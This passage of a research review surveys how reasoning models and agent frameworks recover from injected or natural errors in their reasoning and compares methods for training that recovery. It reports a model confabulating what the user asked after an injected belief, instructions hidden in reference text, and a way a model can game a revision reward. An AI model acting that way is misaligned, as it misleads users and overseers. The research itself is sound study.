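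Average recovery across the 15 models was 56 percent when the distractor came at the start, 77 percent when it came a fifth of the way in, and about 80 percent when it came later. Li and Goyal suspected that models need to restate the question first, even though it is already in the prompt. They tested this by keeping the first paragraph of the model's own reasoning, which raised average recovery from 56 to 84.5 percent for distractors at the start.

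That is a large effect for a paragraph that rarely contains any real working. Puzzlingly, recovery also rose by about 11 points at the 20 percent position, where the original test should usually have included the model's first paragraph too, so something else may have differed between the two runs. At the 80 percent position, average recovery fell slightly, and Qwen3-30B-A3B's fell by 29.5 points.

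### Using somebody else's correct reasoning

A model could do well in a recovery test by ignoring all unfamiliar text, but that would be a problem when the text was correct. Li and Goyal therefore also tested models with correct text. They chose problems that a model had solved at most once in eight attempts and started its reasoning with part of a stronger model's correct solution.

The supplied openings helped little in mathematics. No model solved more than 9.2 percent of the problems that all ten found too hard. On problems chosen separately for each model, the best result was 35.0 percent, but many of those solutions followed openings that gave the answer away. Across the ten models, an average of 18.6 percent of the openings already contained the right answer, though models sometimes rejected it and continued with faulty reasoning. Scores were higher in programming, up to 47.3 percent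 on the shared problems, but most of the openings there also contained the answer.

When the models received the same kind of help on problems they could already solve, they were right at least 98 percent of the time, so another model's text was not simply confusing them. They could continue from reasoning they were capable of producing, but a correct hint seldom helped them solve problems beyond their own ability.

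### What training does to recovery

The 15 models differ in too many ways to show why some recover better than others, so Li and Goyal trained smaller models under controlled conditions. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to imitate either AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B, using only solutions with correct answers.

The students of AM-Thinking-32B became about as good at mathematics as the others but recovered significantly less often. They inherited this weakness from their teacher even though they weren't trained on any of its wrong answers. Li and Goyal conclude that the weakness lies in the style of reasoning, but they don't identify which feature of the style matters.

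They then gave the weak students reinforcement learning. Recovery rose by 15.3 to 28.9 points, closing the gap with the other students, while ordinary scores rose by only 5.4 to 7.6. One plausible reason is that a model learning by imitation is trained only on successful solutions, whereas a model learning from its own attempts also makes mistakes and gets a reward when it recovers from them. Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee good recovery, though, since AM-Thinking-32B had received it too.

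The last experiment followed up on LIMO-32B, which recovered worst and had learned to reason from only 817 selected examples. When small models were trained on 600 or 800 such examples, some saved versions recovered much better than others, even when their ordinary scores were similar. With about 8,000 examples, recovery was stable across versions. LIMO-32B's poor result may therefore partly reflect which version its developers happened to release.

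### One altered step

Von Recum and colleagues also worked with a model's own correct reasoning, but usually changed only its latest step. They inserted a correct step from another model, a wrong step, a false mathematical statement, a paragraph from Wikipedia, a sentence beginning an unrelated line of thought, or random characters. In a seventh condition, another model paraphrased all the reasoning so far.

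Each model then continued each altered text eight times. The main score is the share of problems on which at least five of the eight continuations were right. It was close to 100 percent for most models and most changes in mathematics, science and logic. The smallest model did worst, and early changes did more harm than late ones.

On logic problems, the researchers inserted up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. The additional wrong steps did surprisingly little damage to QwQ-32B, which was right 99.8 percent of the time after one and 99.1 percent after five. The accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model fell more, from 63.4 to 45.6 percent.

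The harmless-looking rewrite caused the most consistent losses. The researchers also swapped models in the middle of a problem to see whether a good start could help a weak model. Recovery depended mainly on which model finished the problem. The 1.5-billion-parameter model recovered on 65.3 percent of problems when it continued its own reasoning and 67.1 percent when it continued QwQ-32B's. QwQ-32B recovered on 97.1 percent when it continued the smaller model's reasoning.

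### Why the three studies disagree

| | Yang and colleagues | Li and Goyal | Von Recum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted text | All or part of a thought | A fifth of the reasoning about another question | Usually one step |
| Position | The very start | The start to 80% | 10% to 90% |
| Source | Handwritten, or R1-Distill models | The tested model | Mostly an ordinary Qwen model |
| Problems | Not limited to ones the tested model could solve | Ones the tested model had solved | Ones all nine models had solved |
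| Score | Accuracy with and without the injection | Share of right answers | Problems with at least five of eight answers right |

The choice of models cannot explain the conflict, because all three studies tested R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The model answered correctly 98.9 percent of the time after one wrong step 30 percent of the way into a logic problem. With Li and Goyal's distractor, it answered correctly only 21 percent of the time when the distractor came at the start, 70.5 percent at the 20 percent position, and 78.5 percent at the 40 percent position.

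Position has the strongest support, since two of the studies varied it and both found that early insertions do more harm. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that even changing the opening word, such as to "Let" or "To", can drastically change how long a model reasons and how accurate it is. Yang and colleagues tested only the start, so they measured recovery where it is hardest. Von Recum and colleagues never inserted anything there, and argue that a misleading start is less realistic because it replaces the model's own reasoning. That is fair if the concern is a slip in the middle of a calculation, but a model that misreads the question at the outset is in a situation closer to the one Yang and colleagues created.

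The effect of length is less certain. When Li and Goyal doubled the distractor's length from a fifth to two-fifths of that of the other reasoning, average recovery at matching positions fell only from about 51 to 47 percent, though they chose the problems separately for each model. But none of the studies compared one misleading sentence with several pages of misleading reasoning on the same model and problem. It is a reasonable guess that a single step is easier to reject because little of the text depends on it.

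In the one direct comparison, it made little difference whether a distractor was in the model's own words or came from another reasoning model. On average, models recovered from 74.9 percent of the first kind and 74.4 percent of the second. However, all of these distractors were in the style of a reasoning model. In von Recum and colleagues' study, an ordinary model wrote most of the inserted steps, and its unfamiliar style might have helped the models notice them. Their rewriting test is evidence against this explanation, because the rewritten text was also unfamiliar in style but made the models less doubtful.

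Models recover better on easier problems. In Li and Goyal's study, average recovery was 32 percent on problems the models had solved once in eight attempts and 66 percent on problems they had solved every time. Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that even a 1.5-billion-parameter model had solved, so the larger models probably had plenty of ability to spare. Nobody has measured how much of the difference between the studies is due to problem difficulty.

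The score also makes recovery look better than it is, because it counts a model as recovering when at least five of eight continuations are right. A model with a 75 percent chance of getting each continuation right would meet that threshold 89 percent of the time, and one with a 90 percent chance would meet it 99.5 percent of the time. But this cannot be the main reason for the high results, because after a single wrong step in a logic problem, every model except the smallest was right in at least 94 percent of individual continuations.

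The distractors in Li and Goyal's study also began with the words "Wait. Let me think". Reasoning models often use these words before abandoning their current approach, so the opening may have led them to treat the distractor as a correction of their earlier work. Li and Goyal did not test the distractors without this opening.

### Doubt as a way back

Von Recum and colleagues noticed that models often wrote something like "Wait, no" soon after a change. They had a language model label whether each of the next 20 sentences expressed doubt about the earlier reasoning. In undisturbed reasoning, 15.3% of sentences did. That share rose sharply after noise or misleading text, then returned to normal within about five sentences.

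Rewriting had the opposite effect. The proportion was 0.068 in the rewritten text and 0.076 in what the reasoning model wrote next. The other model had removed most of the hesitations, and the reasoning model continued in the same confident tone. Its reasoning also became shorter and less accurate.

This fits the idea that doubt helps models recover, but rewriting changed more than the doubt. It was the only condition that replaced all the earlier text. In the researchers' check of the rewrites, GPT-5.1 also classified 2 to 8 percent of them, depending on the subject, as not equivalent to the original. Across the other conditions, successful continuations contained only slightly more doubt than failed ones.

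Adding "Wait" after the inserted text tests the effect of doubt more directly. The table shows the average gain in recovery on logic problems when the change came 10 percent of the way through the reasoning. It also shows how each change affected the length of the reasoning, as a median across nine models, excluding the inserted text.

| Change to the reasoning | Gain from "Wait", in points | Median change in length |
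|---|---|---|
| Correct step from another model | 0.6 | +6% |
| Wrong step | 0.9 | +16% |
| False mathematical statement | 1.1 | +20% |
| Random characters | 2.2 | +18% |
| All reasoning rewritten | 3.0 | −37% |
| Wikipedia paragraph | 3.2 | +158% |
| Start of unrelated reasoning | 20.5 | +35% |

"Wait" made little difference where recovery was already nearly complete. After unrelated reasoning, it raised the score by 20.5 points, so the score must have been below 80 without it, and recovery was not nearly complete in that case. Early, irrelevant reasoning was therefore a weakness in this study, as it was in the other two.

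The effect also depended on the model. At the 10 percent point, "Wait" raised EXAONE-Deep-32B's average recovery by 10.9 points but QwQ-32B's by only 0.3, presumably because QwQ-32B's reasoning already contains enough expressions of doubt.

Yang and colleagues added "But wait, let me think again" to the bad thoughts. Accuracy rose by 15 to 34 points after incorrect and full-length misdirecting thoughts, but still reached at most about half of its normal level. It rose by 2 to 13 points after the other kinds of bad thoughts. An instruction to look for mistakes and correct them had almost no effect, changing accuracy by −5 to +2 points. As with ordinary models, adding doubt to the model's own reasoning works better than instructing it to check for mistakes.

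Doubt can also lead a model in the wrong direction. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) gave R1-Qwen-7B a false belief about what the user had asked for. In one case, the user wanted a haiku about blockchain and the injected topic was mitochondria. The model expressed doubt about the correct topic, writing that "something is off", then claimed that the user had asked for mitochondria and wrote that poem. A model that doubts its reasoning recovers only if it compares that reasoning with the actual question.

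### The cost of recovering

A model that recovers usually has to write more. A wrong step added about 16 percent to the typical length of the reasoning, while a Wikipedia paragraph more than doubled it, enough to turn 10,000 tokens into nearly 26,000. The Wikipedia paragraph contained no mathematical error, so the added length evidently depends on more than how misleading the text is.

For most changes, the averages that von Recum and colleagues report are much higher than these medians. One model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote about five times as much as usual even after a correct step, so most of its extra text cannot come from recovering from an error and may come from the interruption itself. The smallest model was also unusually wordy after a Wikipedia paragraph, writing 665 percent more text.

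A longer answer doesn't mean that the model has recovered from a distraction, and may be a sign that it is still struggling with it. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) placed distractors in the material that came with a question. Models used more tokens and became less accurate, and their longer answers were less accurate than their shorter ones.

### When only the result is wrong

The opposite danger is that a model accepts a finished result and stops checking. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) took correct reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and changed only digits in the calculated results. They asked several models the same question, with the altered reasoning in the user's message under the heading "Below is your previous thought."

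In one problem, the product of two large numbers was 159,973,388,714,262, and the researchers changed it to 159,973,389,714,262. DeepSeek-R1 redid the multiplication correctly until the last addition, then wrote down the altered total, even though its own steps did not produce it.

Cui and colleagues call this a compromising thought. They measure it with

r = D/(2D − C),

where D is the number of altered digits and C is the number that the model copied. If it copies none, r is 0.5, and if it copies them all, r is 1. On word problems with one altered digit, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao all averaged 1. OpenAI's o1 averaged 0.67, which means that it copied the digit about a third of the time, and o3-mini averaged 0.5.

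These figures are very rough because there were only six word problems, and DeepSeek-R1 stopped without answering three of them. The models' behavior is more useful evidence. On the word problems, DeepSeek-R1 spent less time reasoning than when it solved them from scratch, while o3-mini spent more. Models also noticed large changes more often than small ones. A nearly correct result seems to pass a quick check, which fits with the shorter and less accurate reasoning that followed rewritten text.

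### Do reasoning models recover from their own errors?

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned ones on failures that arose naturally rather than being injected. On MATH-500, reasoning models reached the right answer after 40.8 percent of detected failures and ordinary models after 17.8 percent. On a set of visual puzzles, the figures were 23.0 and 8.4 percent.

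In terms of the toy model, training models to reason seems to raise r, the chance of getting back on track, more reliably than it lowers e, the chance of going off track. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, reasoning models made more logical errors than ordinary models but recovered from them more often. On two sets of image questions, reasoning models did better because they made fewer errors. On LogiQA2, a logic test, ordinary models recovered more often than reasoning models.

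Even on MATH-500, reasoning models failed to recover from most of their own errors, far short of near-complete recovery. Some of the difference is probably due to harder problems rather than to whether the models made the mistakes themselves. But the result supports the suspicion that planted errors make models look better at recovering than they are.

A model can also recover after its thinking has ended, as in nine of the successes that Yang and colleagues read. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) investigated cases in which corrupted thinking led to a wrong result but the final answer was right. These cases still occurred, especially in larger models, when the researchers removed the question and left only the corrupted thinking. Those models must therefore have been able to repair the corrupted reasoning, rather than just ignoring it and solving the problem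 again.

### Why the strongest models are missing

The three main injection studies used models from 2025 or earlier with at most 70 billion parameters. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) altered the thinking text of Qwen3-235B and the full DeepSeek-R1, so the method also works on much larger models. Companies hide the thinking text of the leading closed models, so outside researchers can't read or alter it.

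Researchers therefore put the bad text in the prompt instead. Cui and colleagues could include o1 and o3-mini only because they put the altered reasoning in the user's message. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) added distractors to the question, such as mathematical puzzles in a simple counting task. OpenAI's o3 stayed almost perfectly accurate however long it reasoned, while all the Claude models tested became less accurate as they reasoned for longer.

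Newer results on open models are also mixed. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) hid stray instructions in reference text. Thinking made Qwen3 models of up to about 32 billion parameters more likely to be distracted, but it helped some larger models that use only part of their parameters for each token.

None of these substitutes shows how a leading model of late 2026 would handle a bad thought in its own reasoning. If such models share the blind spot that Tsui found for mistakes in a model's own response, the substitutes are also easier than a test on the model's own bad thoughts would be.

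## Which framework holds up best under the same noise and the same budget?

No study appears to have tested all of these frameworks with the same bad steps and the same budget. The closest experiments hold either the noise or the budget equal, and compare only a few methods at a time. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, is a very simple method that samples several chains of thought separately and takes the most common answer. With equal budgets, it usually does at least as well as the elaborate methods. Its main weakness is errors that the chains share.

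### Why published scores cannot be lined up

Published scores often come from different models, and even scores from the same model can be misleading. With GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA, ReAct scored 32 percent and LATS 63 percent, but ReAct made one attempt at each question, while LATS could make up to 50 and received feedback on each answer. The 31-point gap therefore reflects the combined effects of search, extra attempts and feedback.

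Methods that make the same number of model calls can still use different amounts of computation, because a call that scores a step may produce one word and a call that writes a solution may produce thousands. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) sorts methods by whether they apply extra computation to finished answers, one long chain or unfinished answers. Many comparisons leave out part of this computation. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists seven earlier comparisons in which something judged the candidates, and only two counted the judging toward the budget.

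The model and its training can also matter more than the framework. In *Agent-Reflex* (2026), the same injected noise derailed 56.1 percent of one model's runs before special training and 28.5 percent afterwards.

### The same bad examples for several methods

Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, kept the noise equal. Their benchmark, NoRa, has 26,391 questions, each with worked examples in the prompt. They added irrelevant or inaccurate thoughts to the working in those examples but left the final answers correct. An irrelevant thought might be a list of the Earth's oceans in the middle of a sum, and an inaccurate one might be a base-10 addition of two digits in a base-9 problem.

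The table compares five correction or voting methods on GPT-3.5, using the same noisy prompts for each. It shows accuracy in percent on base-9 addition and on questions about family relations. The noisy columns are for the hardest setting, with up to six bad thoughts added for every eight good ones.

| Method | Base 9, clean | Base 9, irrelevant | Base 9, inaccurate | Family, clean | Family, irrelevant | Family, inaccurate |
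|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 46.4 | 26.6 | 6.0 | 45.7 | 41.4 | 28.3 |
| Model corrects its own answer | 24.3 | 12.7 | 12.3 | 21.8 | 21.4 | 24.0 |
| Model rephrases the prompt | 26.2 | 21.9 | 14.3 | 47.9 | 48.1 | 46.5 |
| Random changes to the prompt | 37.4 | 16.5 | 12.4 | 53.3 | 46.7 | 49.3 |
| Model fills in masked parts of the prompt | 47.9 | 24.7 | 8.7 | 54.0 | 57.7 | 53.7 |
| Majority voting | 61.5 | 36.2 | 7.5 | 52.0 | 44.7 | 38.0 |

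On base-9 addition, voting had the highest accuracy with clean examples but also the largest drop, losing 54 points when the examples contained inaccurate thoughts. Self-correction lost only 12 points, but this is weak evidence of robustness because it had already halved the model's accuracy on clean examples. Filling in masked text worked best on family relations, but it scored almost zero on translating commands into long sequences of actions, even with clean examples.

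Voting kept its lead when the added thoughts were irrelevant. It probably failed when they were inaccurate because every chain was generated from the same faulty examples and was likely to copy the same mistake. With no examples, GPT-3.5 scored 7.2 percent on base-9 addition, so the inaccurate thoughts removed all the benefit of the examples. Gemini-Pro, a better model, had the same problem. It solved 88.0 percent with clean examples and dropped 66.8 points at the medium noise level.

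Cleaning the noisy examples helped much more than self-correction. Zhou and colleagues supplied one clean example, had GPT-3.5 rewrite the noisy ones to match it, kept only rewrites that still reached the right answer, and then took a vote. This scored 48.4 percent in the hardest base-9 condition, compared with 17.7 percent for self-correction that stopped as soon as the answer was right.

NoRa tests how models handle bad examples, though, and a model may respond differently to a bad step in its own chain. The methods also had different budgets.

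### Self-critique, debate and search at equal cost

*Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) gave each method the same budget of about 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. It used 100 questions from each of five datasets covering mathematics, everyday knowledge and fact-finding. Voting sampled 20 reasoning chains. Reflexion made up to ten attempts with nine reflections between them, and in debate, six copies of the model answered over three rounds.

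Voting generally beat both methods, though it was about level with them on HotpotQA. Reflexion did worst. It beat voting by a large margin when it used the correct answer to decide when to stop, but with GPT-4 as its evaluator it did worse than with a vote.

GPT-4's judgements help explain this. On GSM8K, it approved 99.2 percent of the right answers but detected only 15.6 percent of the wrong ones. It detected 2.9 percent of the wrong answers on HotpotQA and 46.1 percent on competition mathematics. A judge like this rarely causes right answers to be changed, but it leaves most wrong ones in place, so further rounds use more compute and correct few answers. GPT-4 gave these verdicts without writing any reasoning first, but that may not have mattered much, since reasoning raised its accuracy by less than one point in a small test on 160 answers.

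In debate, a mistake can spread from one copy of the model to the rest, because each copy reads the others' answers before writing its next one. Wang and colleagues found that the answers became more alike with every round.

Tree of Thoughts was the exception, but only with a strong model. On the Game of 24, with GPT-4 it beat voting by a wide margin, even after accounting for cost, but with GPT-3.5 it lost. Performance dropped steeply when random choices replaced the evaluator. With GPT-4 as the evaluator, the success rate was 76 percent and 100 games cost $159.87 at 2023 prices. With GPT-3.5 as the evaluator, the rate was 72 percent and the cost was $33.53.

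Results on one number puzzle are narrow evidence for favouring search, especially since Yu, Li and Wang found that repeated sampling overtook guided search on mathematics problems.

### Why a vote survives one bad step

Chains sampled separately never read one another, so a bad step in one chain costs only one vote. Suppose each chain is right with probability p, and all the wrong chains give the same wrong answer. With an odd number of chains n, the vote is right with probability

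P(vote is right) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) counts combinations, as before.

| Chance that one chain is right | Vote of 5 | Vote of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | 97% |
| 40% | 32% | 17% |

Adding chains makes the vote more reliable if each chain's chance of being right is above one half, and less reliable if it is below. In the toy model, voting reduces the effect of a single derailed chain on the final answer, but it doesn't make any chain more likely to get back on track.

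Assuming that all wrong chains agree gives the worst case for voting. If 40 percent of chains are right and the rest scatter evenly over six wrong answers, each wrong answer gets about 10 percent of the votes, and the right one nearly always wins when there are many chains. Arithmetic slips tend to scatter like this, but misunderstandings tend not to. Suppose a shirt costs $40 after a 20 percent discount and the question asks for the original price. The answer is $50, but a model that adds 20 percent back to the sale price gets $48. If half of the chains make that mistake and 40 percent are right, sampling more chains makes the vote more likely to pick $48.

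Wang and colleagues selected questions on which the model's most common answer was wrong and found that accuracy fell as they added chains. Selecting questions this way partly guarantees that result, but the finding does show that such questions exist. Over a whole benchmark, voting therefore levels off at roughly the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right.

### Comparisons that start from reasoning models

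Most of those results come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared voting and beam search on newer open models. It reports results for both methods with five reasoning models on three sets of competition mathematics problems and one set of science questions. Voting over eight answers beat beam search with a beam width of eight in 17 of these 20 comparisons, tied in one and lost in two. For the three models whose token counts can be compared most directly (GPT-OSS-120B, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B), the two methods' token counts were within about 10 percent of each other.

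Widening the beam did not help any of the model families, and the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B fell sharply once the beam was wider than two. The mathematics sets had only 15 or 30 problems each, so single comparisons mean little, but the overall pattern is strong. This beam search kept the text to which the model assigned the highest probability and had no separate evaluator to reject a fluent but wrong step, so the result is weak evidence about Tree of Thoughts.

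Voting also has an advantage when scorers are weak. In *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), choosing the solution that a good trained scorer rated highest beat voting on problems of medium difficulty, but choosing with a weaker scorer did worse than voting. On the hardest problems, voting did best.

In the most recent comparison, Yang and colleagues tested five inexpensive reasoning models in 2026 and counted every call against the budget. The table shows how many tasks DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed. For mathematics and programming, the model either chose among three of its answers or criticised and revised one. For the agent tasks, it either chose among four plans or reviewed its progress after every two turns. The last column shows the results for a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, which attempted each task once.

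| Tasks | Flash, once | Flash, choosing among candidates | Flash, self-critique | Opus 5.5, once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (60) | 46 | 52 | 48 | 57 |
| Programming (100) | 99 | 96 | 98 | 93 |
| App workflows (160) | 78 | 81 | 55 | 148 |
| Command-line tasks (30) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 13 |

Self-critique barely changed the mathematics score, and only one of the two extra successes came from correcting a wrong answer. It lowered performance on the workflows, where Flash completed 11 tasks that it had failed without reviews but failed 34 that it had completed without them. The reviews stay in the agent's history, so one false criticism can affect every later action, although the experiment doesn't establish that this caused the losses.

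Changing the model made a bigger difference than changing the method. Opus 5.5 beat every version of Flash outside programming, and in mathematics it cost $0.103 per problem, compared with $0.176 for Flash choosing among three answers. (Its programming score would have been 99 if the test environment had not lacked a software library.)

Yang and colleagues also tried different ways of choosing from the same saved answers. In mathematics, across all five models, a vote of three was right 182 times and the model's own choice 185 times, a difference that could be due to chance. In programming, the model's own choice was right 376 times out of 500, compared with 419 for a single attempt. Much of that loss came from the model failing to return a usable choice rather than from bad reasoning. Keeping the first available program in those cases raised the total to 437, and choosing by the example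 tests that came with each problem raised it to 453.

These experiments set a maximum budget for each method, and actual spending differed. They included no tree search and no planted errors.

### Agents with the same faults or the same tasks

*ReliabilityBench* (2026) comes closest to comparing two frameworks under the same noise. It injected tool faults at the same rate into runs of ReAct and Reflexion. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52. Reflexion also made more extra tool calls per fault, 1.8 compared with 1.2. Reliability fell by 7.5 percent with ReAct and 10.0 percent with Reflexion.

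With so few faults, the gap in recovery could easily be due to chance. But reflection could plausibly hurt here, since a temporary fault usually needs only a second try, and an agent that looks for a deeper cause may change a plan that was fine.

In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) compared agent designs on 85 hacking exercises, in which the agent must find a hidden string of text in a vulnerable system. ReAct with GPT-4o solved 83 percent. A version with a planning step, more turns and up to five attempts solved 95 percent. They also built a Tree of Thoughts agent that tried five commands at each step and continued from the two most promising results. It did no better than ReAct with a plan, and it did worse than repeated attempts with plain ReAct.

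The exercises were easy enough that ReAct often needed only one or two turns, which left little for search to improve. The planning step accounted for little of the gain, since the agent solved 81 exercises with it and 78 without it. The designs also differed in their models and turn limits. An agent sometimes submitted the answer to a different exercise, so the models may have seen some of the answers in training.

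Chandra and colleagues tested agents that learn lessons from experiments in a physics simulator, and compared them with ReAct and Reflexion baselines that keep no memory between puzzles. On the two hardest levels, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 11 and 20 percent of puzzles with ReAct, and 82.7 and 96 percent with stored lessons. The budgets were not equal, because the stored lessons came from earlier practice.

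In a follow-up test, the agent had the lessons but no feedback during the puzzle, and it solved 19 percent on average, or 45 percent if it reasoned for longer. When it also learned whether each try had succeeded, it solved 90 percent. External feedback, which only some frameworks receive, can therefore make a far larger difference than the design of the framework.

### Where each design is exposed

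In the table below, E marks a cell that rests on experiments and S one that follows from the structure of the algorithm.

| Framework | Where a bad step enters | What can detect it | Does it stay in context? | New failure the design adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Any step the model writes (E) | The model as it continues, but seldom (E) | Yes (S) | The model builds on its own mistake (E) |
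| ReAct | A thought or a tool result (E) | A later observation (E) | Yes (S) | Loops, and answers built on bad tool data (E) |
| Self-critique | The draft or a false criticism (E) | The model's own review or an outside test (E) | Self-Refine keeps drafts and comments; Reflexion keeps the reflection (S) | Right answers become wrong (E) |
| Tree of Thoughts | A proposed step or a wrong score (E) | The evaluator (E) | Only in its own branch (S) | The search permanently drops a good branch (E) |
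| LATS | An action, a score or a reflection (S) | Observations, scores and rewards (S) | Yes, through failed attempts and reflections (S) | A false reflection misleads other branches (S) |
| Reasoning model | Anywhere, with most harm at the start (E) | The model's own rechecking (E) | Yes (S) | The model rechecks its work on the wrong problem (E) |
| Majority voting | One chain or the shared prompt (E) | Nothing, but other chains can outvote it (S) | Only in its own chain, unless it is in the prompt (S) | More votes make a shared mistake more certain to win (E) |

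The LATS row has no E because its published tests measured only success rates and did not include planted false scores or reflections. Even the cells marked E come from different models and tasks, so they show that a failure happens but not which framework fails that way most often. Voting also needs final answers that a program can compare, and each attempt's actions take effect before the vote, so an agent that books a flight in each of 21 attempts buys 21 tickets.

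## Can recovery from bad steps be trained or built in?

Most of the methods compared so far organise the model's steps differently without changing the model itself. Developers can also try to directly raise r, the chance of getting back on track, by training the model on bad steps or by adding a component that interrupts it at run time.

### Why rewarding right answers is not enough

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually relies on problems with known answers. In GRPO, a common method, the model attempts the same problem several times. Each attempt i gets a reward Rᵢ of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the method then computes

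Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward)/(standard deviation of the rewards).

Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and attempts with a negative A less likely.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem. Fifteen go straight to the right answer, and one makes a mistake, notices it and recovers. All 16 earn the same reward, so none beats the average and the model learns nothing from the recovery. If one of the fifteen had failed instead, the recovery would earn credit, but no more than each attempt that made no mistakes. The reward doesn't distinguish repairing a mistake from avoiding one, and as the model improves, it makes fewer mistakes and so gets less practice at recovering from them.

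Recovery can still improve as a by-product, as it did when Li and Goyal used reinforcement learning on models that had inherited weak recovery from their teacher. But the improvement can be limited. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition mathematics and rewarded only its first answers, which rose from 52.6 to 61.8 percent correct. When they then asked the model to look for mistakes and revise, accuracy fell to 59.4 percent. Revision had lowered the untrained model's accuracy from 52.6 to 41.4 percent, so the training reduced the harm but did not make revision worthwhile.

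### Teaching corrections by example

An approach that takes less compute is to write mistakes and corrections into the training data. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* with three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, using four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudokus. They planted one to four errors in a fifth of the worked solutions and followed each wrong step with the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step. The models learned to imitate the admission and the correction, but were not trained to produce the error itself.

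This raised accuracy in multiplication by less than 5 points compared with training on clean solutions alone. In Sudoku, two models gained about 10 points and the third gained nothing.

The models learned to correct planted errors but did much worse on natural ones, which Wu and colleagues tested by cutting a solution off just after an error that the clean-trained version of the same model had made. Qwen2.5-Math recognised 94 percent of planted errors in Sudoku but only 8 percent of natural ones, and Gemma 3's recognition rate in multiplication fell from 83 to 20 percent. Qwen did better in multiplication, recognising 78 percent of natural errors, but it corrected only 40 percent. In a quarter of the cases it failed to correct, it repeated the wrong result.

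A lack of realism in the planted errors can't explain the multiplication results. Wu and colleagues generated 10,000 planted errors for each of 100 natural ones, and more than 95 percent of every model's natural errors appeared among them digit for digit. A more likely explanation is where the errors occur. An error planted at random usually falls on a step the model would have got right, so the model's own calculation contradicts it, whereas a natural error falls on a step the model gets wrong, so checking tends to confirm it. Qwen's repeated mistakes fit this explanation, though Wu and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

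Wu and colleagues' result also makes one of Tsui's findings less encouraging. Tsui shrank Llama 3.1 8B's blind spot by training it on examples with corrections, but he tested it on errors it had not made itself. Wu and colleagues' models also did well on errors from other sources.

### Practising on the model's own mistakes

Kumar and colleagues ran into the same problem with whole answers. They collected pairs of first and second attempts from Gemini 1.5 Flash and tried several ways of training on them before developing their own method, SCoRe. The table gives percentages of all 500 test problems.

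| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Successful revisions | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Successful revisions, plus right answers left right | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same pairs, plus right answers left right | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
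| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

A model trained only on successful revisions kept changing right answers, while one version also trained on examples of unchanged answers stopped correcting anything. Training on pairs of wrong and correct answers made a model better at correcting stored first attempts but worse at correcting new ones. Similarly, in programming, a model trained on pairs repaired 59.8 percent of faulty programs written by another model, up from 47.3 percent, but made its own programs slightly worse when it revised them.

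Ordinary reinforcement learning on second attempts uses fresh mistakes, but it has an easy way out. The model can earn full reward by writing the best answer it can and then repeating it. SCoRe discourages this in two stages:

1. The model earns a reward for its second attempt only, and a penalty keeps its first attempts close to those of the original model. It can therefore earn more only by revising.
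2. Both attempts earn rewards r₁ and r₂, and the second also gets a bonus of α·(r₂ − r₁). Fixing a wrong answer earns an extra α, breaking a right one costs α, and repeating an answer earns no bonus.

In mathematics, SCoRe mainly trained the model to leave right answers alone. The change in accuracy between attempts went from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones. In the earlier critique formula, b, the share of right answers broken, fell from 30 to 2 percent, and f, the share of wrong answers fixed, rose from about 10 to 14.5 percent. The accuracy above which critique does more harm than good rose from 24 to 86 percent.

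In programming, the training taught the model more actual repair. On HumanEval, its second attempt scored 12.2 points higher than its first, compared with 3.0 points higher before training, mostly because the model fixed more wrong programs.

Revising solutions was also a better use of computation than writing more independent ones. With 32 solutions per mathematics problem, voting raised accuracy by 7.4 points when the model wrote all 32 independently and by 10.5 when it wrote 16 and revised each once. But Kumar and colleagues trained only one round of revision, and their model revised finished answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would catch a bad step midway through a solution.

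### One model that corrupts and repairs

Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, train recovery in the middle of a chain. Their method, GASP, gives the same model two roles with different prompts:

1. The program chooses mathematics problems that the starting model solved four times out of four. A later failure then probably comes from the corruption and not from a lack of ability.
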